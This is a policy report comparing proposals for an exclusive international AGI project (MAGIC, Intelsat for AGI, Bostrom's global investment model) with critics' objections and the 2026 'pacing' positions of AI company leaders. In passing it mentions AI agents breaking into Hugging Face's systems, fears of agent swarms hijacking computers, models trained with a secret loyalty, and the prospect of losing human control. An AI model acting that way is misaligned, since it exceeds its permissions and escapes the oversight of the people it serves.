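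The main change from MAGIC is that member states could stop dangerous work themselves, so they would not have to trust the organisation to restrain itself. The organisation could cut off access to its computers, but states would also have their own safeguards, including collective off-switches and, in extreme cases, intervention by a single country. This partly addresses Bengio's worry about a single point of failure, although the facilities would remain concentrated.

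The plan also tries to explain how reluctant countries could be brought to join. France, the UK, the EU or other willing countries would form an open coalition and announce in advance what kinds of AI development might lead them to intervene. The author hopes these warnings would persuade people elsewhere that racing is self-defeating. The warnings are meant to prevent a conflict, but they could also start one, especially if a nuclear power did not believe them or misunderstood where the limit was. The author replies that an uncontrolled race would create nuclear dangers anyway, and that stating the limits early is safer than stating them late.

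| Endorser | Date | Part endorsed | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | October 2023 | The whole | No later statement found |
| ControlAI | October 2023 | The whole | Prohibition of superintelligence through a verified treaty |
| Hogarth | April 2023 | At least a joint developer | No response to MAGIC found |
| Bengio | September 2023 | Joint development in several labs; shared benefits | Not established |
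| Brundage | Undated | Joint developer; shared benefits | Not established |
| CFG | Undated | Joint developer, for Europe | Not established |
| Aguirre | From 2023 | Ban; treaty with verification | Licensing, liability and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities |
| MacAskill | January 2026 | The whole, with the US holding most of the control | No plans to continue the research |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence plan | 2026 | The whole, with states able to intervene | Unchanged |

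## What do critics among the experts object to?

Most expert critics object to giving one developer control of the most advanced AI, while a few deny that the danger is real or close. They were mostly writing about something other than MAGIC, such as a single Western project, the ownership of AGI companies or worries about superintelligence in general, so their arguments apply much better to some versions of an exclusive project than to others. Supporters concede several of the objections in their own papers.

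### The alternatives to an international project

In the Forethought note that sets out his Intelsat plan, MacAskill compares an international project with three alternatives: a project run by the US government alone, regulated private companies, and a global project led by the UN. He uses "international project" mainly to mean a coalition of democracies that includes the US.

| Compared with | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages |
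|---|---|---|
| US government project | Limits the power of any one country; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; perhaps a larger lead, which leaves room to pause | More bureaucratic; secrets may be harder to keep |
| Regulated private companies | More likely to have a monopoly, so less racing; governments could improve security | More concentrated power; less innovation |
| UN-led project | More feasible; gives less ground to authoritarian governments; harder for a Security Council deadlock to block | Weaker legitimacy; China would be less likely to join, so a race or a conflict is more likely |

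MacAskill tentatively concludes that the international project is the most desirable of the feasible options. He doesn't weight the considerations in his table, so someone who cared more about including China than about feasibility could use it to argue for the UN. MAGIC would have been open to every country, with the US and China as its champions. His conclusion supports his own plan much more than MAGIC, because MAGIC has much of the legitimacy and difficulty that he sees in a UN-led project.

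He hesitates mainly because the arrangement would be very unusual, might make worse decisions because of bureaucracy, and would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, he says he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI will improve its own software less explosively than he had feared, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either change makes a monopoly less useful, because gradual progress reduces the need for an emergency pause, and companies will build safe AI without a treaty if it sells better.

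### Concentrated power

The most developed case against a single developer is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It concerns a merger of AGI work in the West, which resembles Intelsat for AGI more than it resembles MAGIC. The argument has four premises:

- Competing developers check one another, because they have the expertise to spot malpractice and a reason to expose it.
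- Competition also pushes them to sell their best AI widely, whereas a monopolist could keep it and leave everyone else much weaker.
- A single project would work so closely with the US government that the two would no longer be independent centres of power.
- Rules inside the project cannot replace these outside checks, because the people in charge could ignore the rules once they had enough power.

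Some critics argue that a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize control permanently. The group might, for example, train the AI with a secret loyalty, so that it seemed to serve the public but obeyed one person or faction. With no comparable developer elsewhere, few outsiders would have the skill to detect the loyalty.

Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad", but describes this conclusion as very uncertain, partly because power is not the only thing at stake. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimate. Someone who put that chance much higher could accept all four premises and still prefer a monopoly, if they thought it would make the catastrophe less likely.

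MacAskill replies that an international project would have checks that a national one lacks, because each member would fear being disempowered by the others and would insist on limits before joining. These checks depend on the other members having a real veto, which his draft treaty may not give them. He concedes that the US might refuse to give every founder a kill switch for all the data centres. In his more palatable variant, each founder would own a share of the chips and could destroy only its own. This would be a much weaker check, because a government that had seized the project could keep running its own share.

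A different reply is that competition may stop working as a check just when it matters most. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. At some point the first project to build AGI would determine what happened next for the whole world, and it would give power back only if it chose to. Earlier competition between companies would then affect who won, but it wouldn't limit what the winner could do.

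Forethought's 2024 note argues that this outcome is avoidable. Governments could make the leading company offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute. The note also suggests limiting a central project to the initial training and safety testing while private companies adapt and sell its models, which would preserve competition in the use of AI but not in its creation.

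Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. The last of the four premises is the most in doubt, because nobody knows whether an organisation's rules would still bind the people running it after it had become more powerful than any government, and there is no close precedent.

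### Provoking rival states

A monopoly might also frighten countries outside it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke sabotage. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a 2026 Common Dreams opinion article that summarises their argument, says the sabotage could include attacks on data centres. The premises are that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, that rivals would see it coming, and that they would rather risk attacking than submit.

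Hendrycks and his co-authors make this argument against a national bid for dominance. How far it applies to a joint project depends on who joins. If MAGIC had included both the US and China, neither would have had much reason to bomb its laboratory. Intelsat for AGI would seek a monopoly largely controlled by the US and invite China only as an ordinary member, so Chinese leaders might see little difference between it and an American project.

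MacAskill draws the opposite conclusion from the same threat, which his plan treats as a reason for the US to share the project. He lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war among the threats other countries could make if the US tried to build AGI alone. But even if such threats persuaded the US to share the project, countries that stayed out could still attack it.

Forethought's 2024 note also warns of Chinese responses short of war. If the US merged its AGI projects, China might merge its own, try harder to steal model weights, or blockade Taiwan to interrupt the supply of chips. The American lead might then be no larger than before. MacAskill's answer is to offer benefits to countries that respect the limits, especially a promise not to violate their sovereignty. A country that believed this promise would have much less reason to attack. The main dispute is whether any rival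 would believe it, since the project might soon be strong enough to break its promise.

### A slow project, and Bostrom's alternative

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) doubts that an international organisation could act quickly enough to run an AGI project. He argues that the people managing advanced AI may have to make difficult decisions very quickly. He compares this to a military campaign, which needs commanders who can react to events and cannot be run by issuing regulations. International organisations are often slow, and agreeing the treaty to create one could itself take years, so a joint project might start too late or fall behind private competitors. Bostrom points out that no international body runs a frontier AGI project today, nor, as far as the public knows, does any government.

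Bostrom would keep AGI development in companies and let people all over the world buy shares in them. In the most detailed version, a single "AGI Corp" is based in the US, and foreign governments can invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some classes of share carry far more votes than others, and buying those may be limited to citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI. The US government can still block dangerous products or halt development, but it promises not to nationalise the company. Bostrom argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution designed specially for AGI, and that foreign investors would have a reason to want the company to succeed. He does not claim much certainty, and in a preamble to a later version he calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he published it so that people could compare it with the other options.

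Bostrom claims that global share ownership would be fairer than nationalisation, since an American government project would exclude the roughly 95.8% of the world's population who live outside the US. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The nationalised project scores about 0.96 and global share ownership perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both are extremely unequal. Neither figure describes an international project, which would score 0 if a treaty gave everyone on Earth an equal stake. Bostrom accepts that a body like the UN could include more people than his model does, but he doubts that those who now have the power and money would support it. His case against MAGIC therefore rests on speed and feasibility, while fairness counts in MAGIC's favour.

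Bostrom's single-company version is also closer to an exclusive project than it first appears. Governments could restrict competitors' access to chips, and AGI Corp could buy those competitors if the US government agreed not to enforce antitrust law. That might leave only one developer, controlled by shareholders and the US government. He takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

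Supporters of MAGIC, which was meant to move slowly anyway, can reply that slowness is acceptable if nobody else is allowed to race. That addresses delay but not incompetence, because a badly run laboratory could still make a fatal mistake. MacAskill's plan partly addresses both problems by hiring existing companies to do the work and letting a simple majority make most decisions. Bostrom's model has to involve governments, but ordinary regulation would be too slow for it too, so he suggests regular meetings between the company and a dedicated task force, or placing officials inside the company.

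The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the ban on outsiders would hold. If it held, a slow project would delay the benefits of AI, a serious drawback that the MAGIC paper accepts. If outsiders could evade the ban, a careless developer would eventually overtake the careful one.

### More members and fewer secrets

Every state that sends researchers to the project adds people who might be loyal to their own government first and might steal the weights of the project's best model. Whoever had the weights could run the model without following the project's rules. Bostrom raises this problem for a project with staff from nearly 200 countries, and MacAskill lists it as a possible drawback of his own proposal. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that inclusion "may pose a direct tradeoff with security".

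Their answer is to open the moratorium to many states but the most sensitive research to only a few. The project would select researchers based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, national balance. They expect states to accept this because those states would still gain money and safety. But a state with nobody in the laboratory would have to trust others about what was happening there, so greater secrecy would make the project harder for most members to supervise.

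Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as proof that secrets can stay secret, since about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak without the public learning what it was for. But the Soviet Union learned its secrets through spies inside the project. Bostrom mentions the project as a warning about oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman did not find out until after President Roosevelt's death.

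An international project might still be more secure than today's competing companies. Forethought's 2024 note observes that one project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them with. But it would also be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies do. The note does not firmly conclude which effect is larger.

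MacAskill suggests a safeguard called Shamir's Secret Sharing, which divides a secret, such as the key to the encrypted weights, into pieces. A chosen number of pieces will reconstruct the secret, and anyone with fewer learns nothing about it. If nine founders each held one piece and six were required, spies in five governments could not unlock the weights even if they worked together. However, the method protects weights only in storage, and the project would have to decrypt them somewhere to use the model. It also would not protect the methods that researchers know, which a rival could use to train its own model.

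This objection would be much weaker if a small, closely vetted team could do all the sensitive work and the other members were content with that. The second condition is more doubtful, particularly for a country that already distrusts the project's leaders.

### Better algorithms and the compute limit

MAGIC's compute limit would have to fall over time because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Eventually the limit might cover so many owners of ordinary chips that nobody could monitor them all. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a compute threshold "may become unviable" as advanced models get smaller and cheaper.

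A rough calculation shows how soon that might happen. If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and his colleagues cite, then keeping MAGIC's original limit equally strict for ten years would mean lowering it to:

10^24 ÷ 3^10 ≈ 1.7×10^19 FLOP

A single H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so at full speed it would reach that limit in around five hours. A government can plausibly watch a few hundred data centres, but watching every chip for five hours of misuse would be much harder. Progress might slow long before then, and a single chip might lack the memory to train the model, but a halt lasting decades would have to deal with a problem like this.

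The problem could arrive much faster. In Forethought's note, MacAskill takes seriously the possibility that algorithms become five orders of magnitude more efficient within one year. Applied to his proposed limit of 10^27 FLOP, that means:

10^27 ÷ 10^5 = 10^22 FLOP

A developer could then do with 10^22 FLOP what had taken 10^27 a year earlier. His treaty would let the project adjust the limit, but members would have to agree on a new figure and enforce it within months.

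One reply is to restrict research as well, as Scher and his colleagues propose. In a talk about their treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledges that compliance would be hard to verify, especially because inspectors would have to distinguish benign AI from dangerous AI. Research is also harder to inspect than hardware, because inspectors can count the chips in a building, but an idea for a better algorithm can be sent in an email.

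MacAskill's approach is for the project to stay well ahead of its rivals. If it trained with ten times as much compute as its nearest rival and then paused, a rival whose algorithms improved threefold each year would catch up in about two years. With three times as much compute, the project would have one year. MacAskill says even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable, so such a lead might be enough for him, but it would not be enough for anyone who expects the safety research to take decades.

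Critics and supporters agree that algorithms will improve, but they disagree about whether states could control the improvements, or would at least have enough time before a compute limit became useless. Licensing systems that use a compute threshold face the same difficulty, so this objection is not a reason to prefer regulated companies if their regulator would also rely on compute.

### One laboratory and many possible solutions

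If nobody knows which methods will make AI safe, it seems unwise to let one institution choose them. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves expect a variety of approaches and research groups to make faster progress than a centralised laboratory. MAGIC would also restrict the methods behind current models and favour new designs that are easier to understand. If its leaders chose the wrong designs, nobody else could legally test the alternatives at the same scale.

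Forethought's 2024 note adds that competition can help safety as well as harm it. Developers have an incentive to look for faults in competitors' models. They may publish safety research to look responsible, and customers who can recognise a safer product may prefer it. A monopoly would lose these benefits, although the note leaves open whether they outweigh the competitive pressure to cut corners.

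MAGIC partly answers the objection to relying on one laboratory. It would permit a small network of labs, each free to set its own scientific direction. In some versions of the plan, researchers elsewhere could also use the consortium's computers remotely. Outside researchers would work on fundamental questions, such as how to interpret what happens inside a model and how to prove limits on its behaviour. This work doesn't require training a model above the threshold, so much of safety research would remain legal under the ban.

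It is less clear how useful the legal part would be. Methods that work on small models may fail on larger ones, and outsiders could not test this without access to the consortium's systems. This is presumably why Ho and colleagues, in their 2023 review, imagined a joint safety project working with the leading companies, which would continue to build advanced models. MAGIC's required secrecy would make outside checks harder, and dividing its work into compartments would limit what its own scientists could learn from one another.

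MacAskill offers a reason to worry less about variety now. He expects that AI systems that can do research will eventually do most of the work on safety, so he wants to save as much time as possible for the period after they exist. A monopoly that could pause at that point might be worth some lost innovation beforehand. This works only if people can trust the research those systems produce. MacAskill thinks that AI systems with roughly the ability of human researchers could be controlled, or simply paid, even if they were imperfectly aligned. People who want a halt now would not want to rely on that.

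### Is a ban premature?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, rejects the idea that superintelligence is an urgent threat. He has compared worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today to worrying about the safety of turbojets in 1920, according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the same discussion, he expects machines to eventually surpass people in everything that people do well. He argues that engineers cannot make a machine safe before they know how it will work.

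He gave his technical reasons at a summit in India in February 2026. He called large language models a dead end on the way to AGI, Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reported. He said that an AI must be able to predict the consequences of its actions, which language models cannot do, and that no robot yet has the abilities of a cat. He estimated that all the text on the public internet contains about as much information as a child sees in four years, so he does not think that training on text alone can produce human-level intelligence.

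In October LeCun argued against slowing AI development. He told an audience in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said AI improves gradually in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, takes a similar view. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and says it does real harm when it dominates public debate.

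Critics of a ban would argue, roughly, that current methods do not lead to superintelligence, and that whatever does will develop gradually enough for people to respond. They would add that rules written for a machine nobody knows how to build will restrict useful work without making anyone safer.

The claim about current methods is the most contested. In Seoul, LeCun said that today's AI only reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions are large, because AI research consists mostly of mathematics and software. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the deterrence paper and is now Meta's chief AI officer, disagrees with LeCun about how much time is left. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes him as writing that "Superintelligence is arriving", and he says that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves.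 LeCun could reasonably ask for better evidence, since this is a forecast and Wang's company is building such models.

They would also disagree about what the accidents of 2026 show. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable". He said that the agents did what people had asked and that the isolated environments meant to contain them were badly designed. He may well be right about the cause, but if leading companies cannot build a secure test environment, that is also an argument for moving the riskiest work to a heavily guarded facility, as MAGIC proposes.

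Supporters of a ban do not need to prove that superintelligence is close. If the first serious failure could cause extinction, a ban that comes ten years early is a much smaller mistake than one that comes a day late. Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that humanity would not get a second opportunity to avoid extinction, and Miotti says that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. LeCun's answer is that he believes progress will be gradual, which implies that smaller failures will come first and people will learn from them.

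His criticism counts against banning AGI development outside the project, but not against a joint laboratory. If AGI is far away, nobody needs a monopoly on it, and the ban loses its justification. Engineers made jet engines safe by building and testing them, and governments could fund the equivalent work in AI without forbidding companies to do the same.

The harm from acting too early also depends on what the law would ban. Miotti's current proposal would prohibit only superintelligence, and if LeCun is right that nobody knows how to build it, companies would lose very little for now. MAGIC's limit of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped them from training large language models that people were already using, which LeCun considers harmless. It also might not have covered the different kind of AI he is trying to build, if that needed less compute.

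## How have the leaders of frontier AI companies responded?

The heads of the leading AI companies want governments to regulate frontier AI development, and several want to slow it down, but they expect companies to keep doing it. It is not clear whether any of them has commented on MAGIC or another exclusive project by name, so the best guide to their positions is what they say about the separate parts of such a project. In 2023, OpenAI mentioned something close to one of those parts, a government-led project, as a way for developers to coordinate, but by November 2026 it was arguing for a market in which many companies can succeed.

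### OpenAI's suggestions in 2023

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from early 2023, argues that stopping AGI development forever is neither possible nor desirable. It also says that the benefits and governance of AGI, and access to it, should be widely and fairly shared. MAGIC is compatible with both statements, since it would postpone AGI and then share what the consortium produced.

In May 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a note on governing superintelligence, which the MAGIC paper later cited. According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, a Romanian news report, they wanted an international body to inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how developers deploy and secure their models. The body would focus on the most powerful AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses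 share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* quotes their warning against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar".

The note also asked the leading developers to coordinate before then. According to Antena 3, it suggested either a government-led project or a collective agreement to limit the growth of AI capability. The first is at least a step towards a joint developer, so Altman's early support went slightly beyond an inspectorate. The second is close to what companies now call pacing. An exclusive project would combine the two, but the note offered them as alternatives.

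The three founders also doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence. It becomes cheaper to build every year and the number of developers is growing quickly, so they thought stopping it would take something like global surveillance, which might still fail. This counts against both MAGIC's ban and a permanent halt, since either would have to catch every developer. But the founders' own inspectorate would have the same problem, because developers could hide from its audits too.

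In a later statement, *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects periods when it will have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before "proceeding". OpenAI might therefore accept a joint safety project for a time, but the word "proceeding" implies that it would then go back to building AGI itself.

### The turn to pacing in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the least sensible people sounding the alarm about AI in 2023 and 2024 became the most prominent, and that they called for "extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them. MAGIC dates from that period and asked for an immediate halt, but Amodei does not name anyone in the passage, so it does not establish what he thinks of MAGIC.

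Anthropic had supported state laws that make companies disclose more about their safety work, but by June Amodei was calling for much stricter, binding regulation. He compared frontier models to airplanes and suggested an agency like the US Federal Aviation Administration to require technical testing. He also wanted the government to have the legal power to block dangerous releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic also wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors.

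In July, employees addressed the subject in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that 1,134 staff supported it, including people at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their support is evidence of opinion inside the companies but does not commit their employers to anything.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, used the same phrase for a plan to slow the whole industry. He said he had changed his mind over the previous few months because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement) and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

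Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of its employees, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
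- The US and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". He also wrote that slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act in the world coherently enough to be worth studying for those dangers. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks current models are much more informative, so an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

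Amodei's argument is a serious objection to the original MAGIC proposal, although he did not present it as one. If the important failures appear only in more capable models, researchers who had to prove GPT-4-level models safe before moving on might have spent years studying models that did not have those failures. Supporters of MAGIC could answer that a company learned about these failures by letting its agents attack somebody else's computers, and that a guarded laboratory could have built more capable models later. But the laboratory would first have had to prove its GPT-4-level models safe, which would probably have been hard if Amodei is right.

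### The replies to Amodei

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman agreed within hours, and that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Altman said that OpenAI would let independent evaluators in as well. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing", according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

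Altman soon explained that the "pacing" he was agreeing to meant accepting slower progress than companies could otherwise make, but not "stopping", the Free Press Journal reports. OpenAI had started writing a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before training runs that it expected to make a model much more capable. He thought that companies could begin this kind of work without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. He saw the clearest need for government support in international coordination.

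He also warned that humanity could lose control to AI, and that a person, company or country could gain far too much power by controlling it. He repeated the second warning to the UN Security Council later that month, when he opposed concentrating advanced AI in a few companies or countries, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI’s Sam Altman*. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, from June, applies the same concern to governments.

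Altman's warnings do not strictly rule out an international project with many members, since it would not be a single country or company. They would apply more directly to Intelsat for AGI, in which the US would hold most of the shares. Still, someone who thinks that distributing power widely makes the future safer would need a good reason to accept any monopoly.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more pessimistic in a September post called "An Alien Mind". He worried that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, MyJoyOnline reported. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns* says that he did not think AI laboratories could address the risks alone. He wanted common safety standards and closer cooperation with governments, which would leave the laboratories in place.

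### The law that Amodei wants

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Amodei turned his September plan into an outline for American legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, describes how they would work:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
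- Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests.
- Outside evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future models.
- If a model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards, the government could block its training or use.

The last of these comes closest to addressing the concern in the MAGIC paper that tests on finished models come too late. Embedded evaluators could watch each training run, and a government could order the company to stop. That would meet the concern without transferring the work to an international laboratory, provided that the evaluators see what employees see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary that supports most of the proposals, Zvi says that companies have already fallen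 short of their promise of such access because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Anthropic also announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It did this to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and InfoCom reports that Amodei denied that a security incident had caused the delay. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Dozens of technical staff had also moved to safety and security work, with more than 100 others to follow.

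Anthropic has imposed a much shorter waiting period on itself than the one it wants in law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei proposes slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

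Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI takes over its own improvement. The waiting periods would then add up to:

6 × 14 = 84 days

6 × 60 = 360 days

6 × 90 = 540 days

Anthropic's voluntary wait would add less than three months. The legal wait would add 12 to 18 months, which is within the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. All three figures are upper limits, because a company could keep using the previous model for research during each wait. The gain would be smaller if AI needed fewer generations, or if the waits encouraged companies to make each generation a bigger step.

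### Amodei's case against a halt

Amodei still thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's first reason is a strong objection to an American halt that China ignores, but MAGIC proposed a halt under a treaty that China would help to lead. Zvi makes a similar point and asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. His answer would show whether his objection is about feasibility or whether he disagrees with MAGIC even on its own assumptions. His other two reasons suggest the latter, because any halt would delay the benefits of AI, even if everybody joined it, and nobody needs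 to replace the companies if they can make AI safe at a careful pace.

The third reason is therefore the most important, and Zvi says the essay does not explain why Amodei believes it. The events of 2026 do not settle whether Amodei is right. Current models are useful and mostly do what people ask, which supports his view, but companies have repeatedly failed to contain agents much less capable than superintelligence.

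Amodei's approach to China also differs from MAGIC's. He wants the US to stop shipping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off its remote access to data centres, which he says would preserve an American lead and give companies room to be careful. MAGIC would use similar export controls, but only against countries that stayed out of the treaty or broke it. If China faced the controls whether or not it signed, it would have less reason to sign. Amodei still supports some kind of international agreement to coordinate with China on safety, but he wants to negotiate it from a position of strength.

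### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They say people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

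The outline in Amodei's second essay would let a model become more capable if its safeguards kept up. OpenAI goes further and also wants to limit the gap in capability between AI and people. The permitted gap could widen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each new threshold. Constantin quotes the company as saying that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future.

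OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Unlike MAGIC's compute threshold, a perplexity limit would account for better algorithms that make a model more capable with the same amount of compute. But inspectors could measure perplexity only once there was a model to test, so they would have to test it repeatedly during training to catch a dangerous system early. Perplexity also measures only text prediction, which is just part of what current AI does, and later training could make a model much better at acting as an agent without a matching change in its score.

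The proposal leaves out most of what a treaty or law would need. Constantin points out that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The first limit is supposed to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This makes sense in principle, but a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether they can.

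OpenAI is much clearer about who should build frontier AI. The essay says that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes its support for "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed", rather than a race that only one company wins. OpenAI was writing about companies and may not have had an international consortium in mind. But a consortium with a monopoly on frontier AI would end that competition, so this is the clearest conflict between OpenAI's position and MAGIC's exclusivity.

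At about the same time, Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chair, endorsed UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Axios that there was no way forward without regulation. Hassabis's endorsement supports at most the treaty part of the proposal for an exclusive international project, and Suleyman's remark is consistent with almost any form of government control.

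### Why pacing leaves development with companies

The main statements compare with the four parts of an exclusive project as follows.

| Statement | Joint developer | Outside ban | Treaty with verification | Shared benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | Possibly, through a government-led project | No | An international inspectorate | A general aim in its other writing |
| Amodei, September 2026 | No | No | Coordination with other countries, if verifiable | Through AI products and scientific progress |
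| Amodei, November 2026 | No | No; the government could block particular models | Mainly US law, with some coordination abroad | Through AI products and scientific progress |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No | No; shared limits for every developer | Shared standards, with no inspector named | Wide access through many companies |
| Hassabis, November 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | A global pact | Not mentioned |

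Pacing would regulate when a company may take its next step, whereas MAGIC would prohibit that step however safe the company's model was. The 2026 statements by Amodei and OpenAI are therefore best understood as proposing alternatives to an exclusive project in response to some of the same concerns.

The leaders also support one of the main premises of the proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues, that developers who take more care lose out to those who take less. OpenAI now says that shared standards are needed so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and that pausing work on its most capable models in September came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei likewise compares a six-week delay with the few months that separate the leading companies. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies.

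The companies instead conclude from this premise that competition can continue above a minimum standard, because a rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of obeying it. This would work well if regulators knew what the minimum should be. If they set it too low, a company that took more precautions than required would still be at a competitive disadvantage, which is the problem MAGIC's monopoly was supposed to solve. The rule would also have to bind developers abroad, which a US law could not do without a treaty or very effective export controls.

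Another reason for Anthropic to want competitors is that its strategy, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", depends on influencing them. When one of Anthropic's safety practices attracts new recruits, Amodei tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. An exclusive project would avoid that trade-off, but it would also have no competitors whose example or complaints could make it improve.

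Some employees would go further than their employers. According to reporting that VandeHei and Allen describe, many at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. The MAGIC proposal also included a halt, but there is no indication that these employees want governments to build the next models instead.

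### Commercial interests and stated reasons

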